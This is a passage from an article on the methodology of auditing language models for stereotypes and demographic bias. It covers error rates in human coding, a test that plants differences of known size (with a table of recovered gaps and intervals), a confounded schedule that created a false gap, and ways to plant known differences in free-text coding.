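The check in *StereoTales* shows that this takes a large sample. Le Jeune and colleagues compared their coding models with human labels on 30 stories and found contradictions in 4.8% of cases on average. For the character's professional field, the rate was 13.3%, or 4 of the 30 stories. That is compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 30%, even before dividing the stories by group.

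One-word answers are much easier to check. Each distinct word needs only one human code, which applies wherever the word appears, so coders can start with the words that account for most of the difference between two groups. They can then code the same words again with the groups visible. The blind coding lost some of the meaning of words whose codes change, such as "conservative".

### Planting a difference of known size

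Human coding measures errors in single responses, but it does not show whether the whole audit would detect a stereotype. To test that, an auditor can add a difference of known size to the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, for an audit of decisions by five language models. They sent the models 40,726 requests, using job, credit and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

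Finding no difference between the groups could mean that the models treated them alike or that the audit wasn't sensitive enough to detect a difference. To find out which, the researchers added artificial differences, measured in rank positions, to the medical rankings.

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
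| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit reliably detected differences of 0.25 and above, but not the two smaller ones. An earlier study had reported a difference of 0.067 positions, which this audit could easily have missed. After collecting 3,000 more rankings of four job applicants each, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring, but not in credit or medical decisions.

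They also found a false difference in one of their own checks. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to receive ratings about 0.4 points lower than those with white names, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications. An auditor of free text can make the same mistake if the prompts for two groups differ in anything besides the group.

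Planting a known difference also works for free text. The auditor shuffles the group labels to remove any real difference, then selects responses that are not about sociability, equal to 10% of one group's total, and replaces them with words that people have coded as sociability. The true gap is now about 10 percentage points. If the encoder misses 20% of sociability words and wrongly includes 10% of others, the auditor will measure a gap of about 7 points.

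A second version plants different words at the same rate, such as "outgoing" for one group and "hospitable" for the other. The true gap in sociability is then zero, so any consistent gap over many shuffles comes from the coding. Coding the same planted data with SBERT and with the audited model's own embeddings would show which distorts the comparison more.
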